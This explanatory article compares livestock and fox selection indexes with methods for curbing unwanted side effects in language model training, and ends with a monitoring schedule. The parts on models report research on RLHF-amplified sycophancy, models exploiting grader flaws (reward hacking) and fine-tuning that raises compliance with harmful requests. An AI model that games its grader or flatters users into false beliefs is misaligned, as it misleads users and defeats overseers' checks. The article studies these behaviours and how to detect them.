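| 0.8 | 0.12 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 83% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |

The 0.21 in the calculation equals 0.25 × (1 − 0.4²), the part of the inherited variation in docility that is independent of moult date. The index can use only this part. It shrinks to zero as the genetic correlation approaches 1, because every inherited difference in docility then comes with a difference in moult date.

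The index also needs a good estimate of the genetic correlation. In the early junglefowl generations, such estimates had standard errors of about 0.34 or more. If the true correlation in the foxes were 0.34 higher than the breeder's estimate, the moult would still shift by 1.4 days per generation under her index, which is nearly as large as the side effect she wanted to prevent. If it were 0.34 lower, the moult would shift by the same amount in the opposite direction.

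### What livestock breeders gained by widening their indexes

For decades, livestock breeders selected mainly for production. *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals* (Rauw, Kanis and colleagues, 1998) reviewed the consequences in poultry, pigs and dairy cows. In a natural outbreak of the bacterial disease erysipelas, 11.8 per cent of turkeys from a line selected for body weight died, compared with 1.6 per cent of an unselected control line. The selected turkeys also stayed motionless for longer after handling, a sign of greater fear, so selecting for a physical trait had also changed a behavioural one.

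The size of these effects varied widely between experiments. In one dairy experiment, cows selected for milk took 217 days to conceive after calving and control cows took 74, but there were only ten cows per group. In an experiment with Jersey cows, based on 1,056 observations, selected cows took 110 days and control cows took 99.

Norwegian Red cattle breeding is the best-documented case of selection on a broader index. In 1978, the breed became the first to be selected directly for health, according to Ag Proud's *The empty sick pen*. One target was clinical mastitis, a painful infection of the udder. *Clinical mastitis in Norwegian cattle* used records from more than 1.2 million cows to estimate the disease's heritability at 0.035 and its genetic correlation with protein yield at 0.25. Because this correlation is positive, selecting for protein yield alone should increase mastitis.

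Selection can be effective even at a heritability of 0.035 if each bull has enough daughters. Those cows had only 2,043 fathers, or nearly 600 daughters per bull, and averages over that many daughters capture about 84 per cent of the inherited variation among the bulls. A fox breeder with a few hundred animals couldn't select nearly as accurately against such a weakly inherited trait.

Heringstad, Klemetsdal and Steine (2007), in *Selection Responses for Disease Resistance in Two Selection Experiments*, compared two groups of Norwegian Red cattle, one selected for protein yield and the other for low mastitis. After five generations of cows, the groups differed genetically by 10 percentage points in the frequency of mastitis. The low-mastitis group also had less of two other diseases, by 1.5 and 0.5 points, although the experimenters hadn't selected against either, but its genetic merit for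 protein yield fell. These figures are breeding values from a statistical model. The experiment had no unselected group, so the 10 points include both the increase from selecting for yield and the decrease from selecting against mastitis.

The national programme did not have to accept that fall in yield, because it selected for both traits at once. A genetic correlation of 0.25 leaves about 94 per cent of the inherited variation in each trait independent of the other. Ag Proud reports that the breed's genetic trends show both traits can improve. Fertility had also been part of the index for decades. *Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions* (Butler and Moore, 2018) reports that it stayed roughly constant in Norwegian Reds between 1985 and 2005 while it declined elsewhere.

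Ireland changed its index after cow fertility had declined. Between 1990 and 2001, the share of cows that calved after their first insemination fell from 55 to 44 per cent. In 2001 the national programme introduced an index that included traits besides production, and fertility later accounted for 35 per cent of its weight. Butler and Moore write that intervals between calvings have since levelled off or shortened in many countries.

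The indexes explain only part of this recovery. *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* notes that pregnancy rates in the United States rose more than the cows' genetic merit for fertility, so better management must have contributed. The Irish decline was partly due to imported cattle, not only a side effect of selection within a herd. Farmers had imported so much American stock that the share of Holstein genes rose from 8 to 63 per cent, and those cows came from a system with much richer feed than grass.

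### Penalising the unwanted trait in training

The nearest equivalent for a trained model is a penalized reward, the task reward minus λ times a score for the unwanted trait. Soubki and colleagues suggest this as a remedy for hitchhiking but didn't test it.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how large the penalty has to be. In their idealised model of training, an answer's probability is multiplied by e^(βr) and then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1. Here r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of training. For a question in which the user states a false belief, let m₁ be the average of e^(βr) over the answers that agree with the user, and m₀ the average over those that don't. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from increasing is

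λ = ln(m₁/m₀) / β

or zero if this is negative. Suppose a model agrees 30 per cent of the time, agreeing answers earn 1 point, other answers earn 0.5 and β is 1. Training would raise agreement to 41 per cent. A penalty of 0.5 on agreeing answers keeps it at 30 per cent, and the ranking within each kind of answer doesn't change. As with the restricted index, the weight makes the expected change in the second trait zero. A single penalty for all questions is more practical, but it holds agreement steady only on average.

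Shapira and colleagues tested the diagnosis but not the remedy. They used publicly available reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question, and the agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. When they sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement increased on those questions and decreased on the rest. An engineer can therefore check a reward for this side effect before training.

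There is some evidence that penalties work. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) derived a sycophancy score from the reward model's internal activity and combined it with the reward. Shapira and colleagues report that this reduced sycophancy when the system picked the best of several answers. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) tried a reward based partly on whether an answer was more common than expected. In a small model, one version lowered the sycophancy score by 0.19 and raised accuracy when the user's statement was present by 0.13 or 0.20, depending on the prompt.

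*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports the largest effect. On coding tasks, ordinary reinforcement learning produced a model that exploited flaws in the grader 49.8 per cent of the time. Adding a regulariser, an extra term that limits how training changes the model, reduced this to almost zero while keeping most of the gain in accuracy. The method doesn't require the engineer to detect the cheating first.

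By contrast, the penalty in *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) is only a proposal. It would lower the reward when an answer's emotional tone is too similar to the user's, and the paper calls its weights a theoretical baseline. For many purposes, it also targets the wrong thing, because a model can endorse a false belief in a neutral tone.

### Choosing partners and running several lineages

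An engineer can also remove the conditions that reward an unwanted trait. In the Hanabi experiment, shuffling the colour names helped agents play with strangers, with almost no drawback. But the benefit depends on the kind of variety introduced, and some partners do harm.

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, trained a language model to be empathetic in conversations with simulated users, whose emotional reactions set the reward. They varied, from 0 to 50 per cent, the share of these users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested the resulting models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault.

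For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers among users in training, the models cleared 3 to 4 percentage points more of the posters whom readers had found at fault. Without validation-seekers, the models cleared 34 to 36 per cent of these posters, compared with 34 per cent before training. The models still distinguished posters who were at fault from those who were not as well as before, but they became more likely to side with both. Asking for honesty made little difference. The share cleared rose by 11 points among at-fault posters who asked to be told if they were wrong, and by 13 points among those who made no request.

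Removing the validation-seekers therefore prevented the side effect. The share of these users had no detectable effect on scores on a standard test of emotional intelligence, though differences between repeated runs could have hidden a small drop from removing them. In real use, however, an engineer can't exclude people who want reassurance. Telling the model what each user wanted didn't solve the problem either, because the model then endorsed almost everyone who wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault.

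The same experiment supports training more than one lineage. Two runs with 24.6 per cent validation-seekers raised endorsement of at-fault posters who asked for honesty by 13.4 and 6.4 points, and two runs with 50 per cent raised it by 10.6 and 20.9 points. An engineer who had only the 13.4-point and 10.6-point runs could have concluded that more validation-seekers do less harm.

If she trains several lineages, she can also keep the one with the smallest side effect. If the side effect follows a bell curve across runs, the smallest of three should be about 0.85 standard deviations below the average. This requires two more training runs. Part of the apparent advantage will come from measurement error, so she should measure the chosen lineage again with new questions. None of these studies tested this procedure.

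### Correcting internal directions

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced *persona vectors* in 2025. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a method for finding one. A researcher describes a trait in words, collects answers that show it and answers that don't, and subtracts the model's average internal activity for the second group from its average for the first. The result is a direction in that activity, and subtracting it while the model writes suppresses the trait.

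*Preventative steering* uses the same vector during fine-tuning, in the opposite direction. If the training examples are flattering, the engineer adds the flattery vector to the model's activity while it learns from them. The model then already produces flattering text, so training pushes the weights less towards flattery. She removes the vector after training.

Earlier tests found that the method preserved general knowledge. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested for other changes. They fine-tuned three models on examples of sycophancy or hallucination (stating invented facts), with steering of various strengths. The table compares no steering with the strongest steering against hallucination. "Harmful requests fulfilled" is the model's failure rate on HarmBench, a standard test.

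| Model | Hallucination score with strongest steering | Harmful requests fulfilled: no steering | Strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Without steering, the models scored between 89 and 100 per cent for the trained trait. Steering therefore reduced hallucination only partly, and very little on Llama, but it greatly increased refusals of harmful requests. General knowledge scores varied by at most 2.1 points within any series of steering strengths, so testing only general knowledge would not have revealed the change.

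This apparently welcome side effect may partly reverse damage from fine-tuning on the hallucination examples, which seems to have made the models much more willing to fulfil harmful requests. Tang and colleagues also didn't test harmless requests, so the steered models may refuse those more often too. Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects. On the larger Qwen model, there was no overall change on HarmBench, but compliance with another set of unsafe prompts rose from 42 to 59 per cent. Each result comes from a single run.

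Persona vectors for different traits can overlap, which helps explain such side effects. *PERSONA* (2026) found that the vectors for opposite traits point in strongly opposed directions. This overlap is an internal counterpart of genetic correlation, and engineers can calculate it before steering.

### How the corrections fail

*The measure improves while the trait persists.* A common test for sycophancy checks whether a model changes its answer when the user states an opinion. A model that never changes its answer gets a perfect score, as *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* points out, even if its answers are wrong and it ignores good evidence. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) guards against this with a reward that has separate terms for resisting pressure, following evidence and avoiding flattery.

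A measure can also pick up the wrong trait from the start. Scores on an existing test of validation did not rise in Zhang and colleagues' models, even though those models cleared at-fault posters 6 to 25 percentage points more often. The test counted most warm replies as validating, including those that told the poster they were wrong. A penalty based on it would have discouraged warmth and done little about false reassurance. Even a good detector makes mistakes, and training against it favours answers that exploit those mistakes, as Shapira and colleagues acknowledge. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that simple penalties can fix sycophancy on the surface without fixing the strategies inside the model that produce it.

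*Traits that a correction doesn't target can still change.* Qasir and Heringstad found that Norwegian Red cows selected for milk and those selected for mastitis resistance produce different amounts of methane, though neither group was selected for that trait. In models, one correction can have opposite effects on two faults. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested methods that train a model to respond consistently to different versions of a prompt. Two of them reduced exploitation of the grader by 55 and 49 points in models prone to it, but raised sycophancy by 19 and 10 points in sycophantic models.

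A restricted index can create a side effect. Suppose litter size in foxes has a genetic correlation of 0.5 with moult date and none with docility. Selecting for docility alone would leave litter size unchanged. But the index that keeps moult date constant also favours genes for early moulting, and these reduce litter size by 0.14 genetic standard deviations per generation.

*Estimates of correlation go out of date.* According to a review that Rauw and colleagues cite, studies of dairy cows before 1970 found little or no association between high milk yield and poor fertility, but studies after 1975 reported an association more often. Imported animals can also change a correlation. *Molecular characterization of a long range haplotype affecting protein yield*, by Sodeland, Grove and colleagues, describes a stretch of chromosome that an imported Holstein brought into the Norwegian Reds. It contains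 a region that affects protein yield and, about 2 million base pairs away, one that affects mastitis. The closeness of the two regions may explain part of the unfavourable correlation between protein yield and mastitis. If so, the correlation will weaken as recombination separates the regions.

The restricted index probably also slows progress on docility more over time. It favours genes that make foxes docile without affecting the moult, and once every fox carries those, the remaining variation in docility comes increasingly from genes that affect both traits. Soubki and colleagues warn that a model's internal direction for a trait may rotate during training, so a fixed persona vector could gradually stop measuring that trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) maps how such vectors combine but leaves open whether the map still holds after fine-tuning.

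### A monitoring schedule

Because every correction can fail in these ways, a selection programme needs to track a fixed panel of traits it is not selecting for, chosen before selection starts. For foxes, the panel might include moult date, litter size, body weight, stress hormones and activity in an empty arena. For a language model, it might include accuracy when the user states a false belief, endorsement of people who are in the wrong, refusal of both harmful and harmless requests, performance with unfamiliar partners, and answer length. Important traits need at least two different tests, since Tang and colleagues' safety tests often gave conflicting results. The engineer should also exclude some tests from every penalty and every decision about which lineage to keep, so that she is not selecting on the whole panel and still has an independent check.

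| When | What to measure | Compare with |
|---|---|---|
| Before selection | The whole panel, in repeated control runs or several families | Each other, to find the normal variation |
| After the first generation, or the first tenth of training | The whole panel | Controls at the same stage |
| Every two or three generations, or at regular intervals in training | The whole panel, and the correlations behind any index or penalty | Controls and the previous check |
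| At the end | The whole panel and the tests kept aside | Controls and saved copies of the starting population |
| After release or further breeding | The whole panel, at longer intervals | The results at the end of selection |

Checks during training are necessary because side effects appear at different times. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, models trained with 50 per cent validation-seekers had changed by step 30 of 100, but those trained with 24.6 per cent did not change until step 60 or 100. Sycophancy can also rise and then fall, as it did in four of five experiments with the reward based on unexpectedly common answers, peaking about halfway through the first pass over the training data.

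The threshold for stopping has to be larger than the normal variation between controls and no larger than the change the programme can tolerate. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* used cut-offs of 5 and 10 percentage points for counting a change as more than neutral. A 5-point threshold would have worked well in Zhang and colleagues' main experiment. Runs without validation-seekers stayed within 3 points of the starting model, while runs with 50 per cent validation-seekers would have crossed the threshold by step 30. It would have worked less well with their second model, Llama, where one run without validation-seekers rose by 6 points.

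The number of questions matters too. If a behaviour occurs about a third of the time and two models each answer 500 separate questions, the difference between them has a standard error of 3 percentage points. With a threshold of two standard errors, a panel of 20 traits would produce about one false alarm per check. With a threshold of three, a false alarm would occur in about one check in 20, but getting three standard errors down to 5 points would take about 1,600 questions per model. Giving both models the same questions usually reduces that number.

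Breeders need thresholds that widen over time, because chance differences between lines accumulate. In the fox example, the standard deviation due to chance grows from 1.2 days after one generation to 3.7 days after ten. If the breeder can tolerate a shift of 10 days, selecting for docility alone would reach that limit in about six generations.

Whoever runs the selection should write down the thresholds before seeing any results, along with what they will do if a trait crosses one. Zhang and colleagues set such a rule before testing two publicly released empathetic models. Only one met it, and they reported the failed prediction. For a selection programme, the rule could be to stop, repeat the measurement on new animals or questions, and compare the replicate lines. If the change is real, the breeder re-estimates the correlations and adjusts the index. An engineer can resume training from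 the last saved copy that passed every check, using a different reward or mix of partners.
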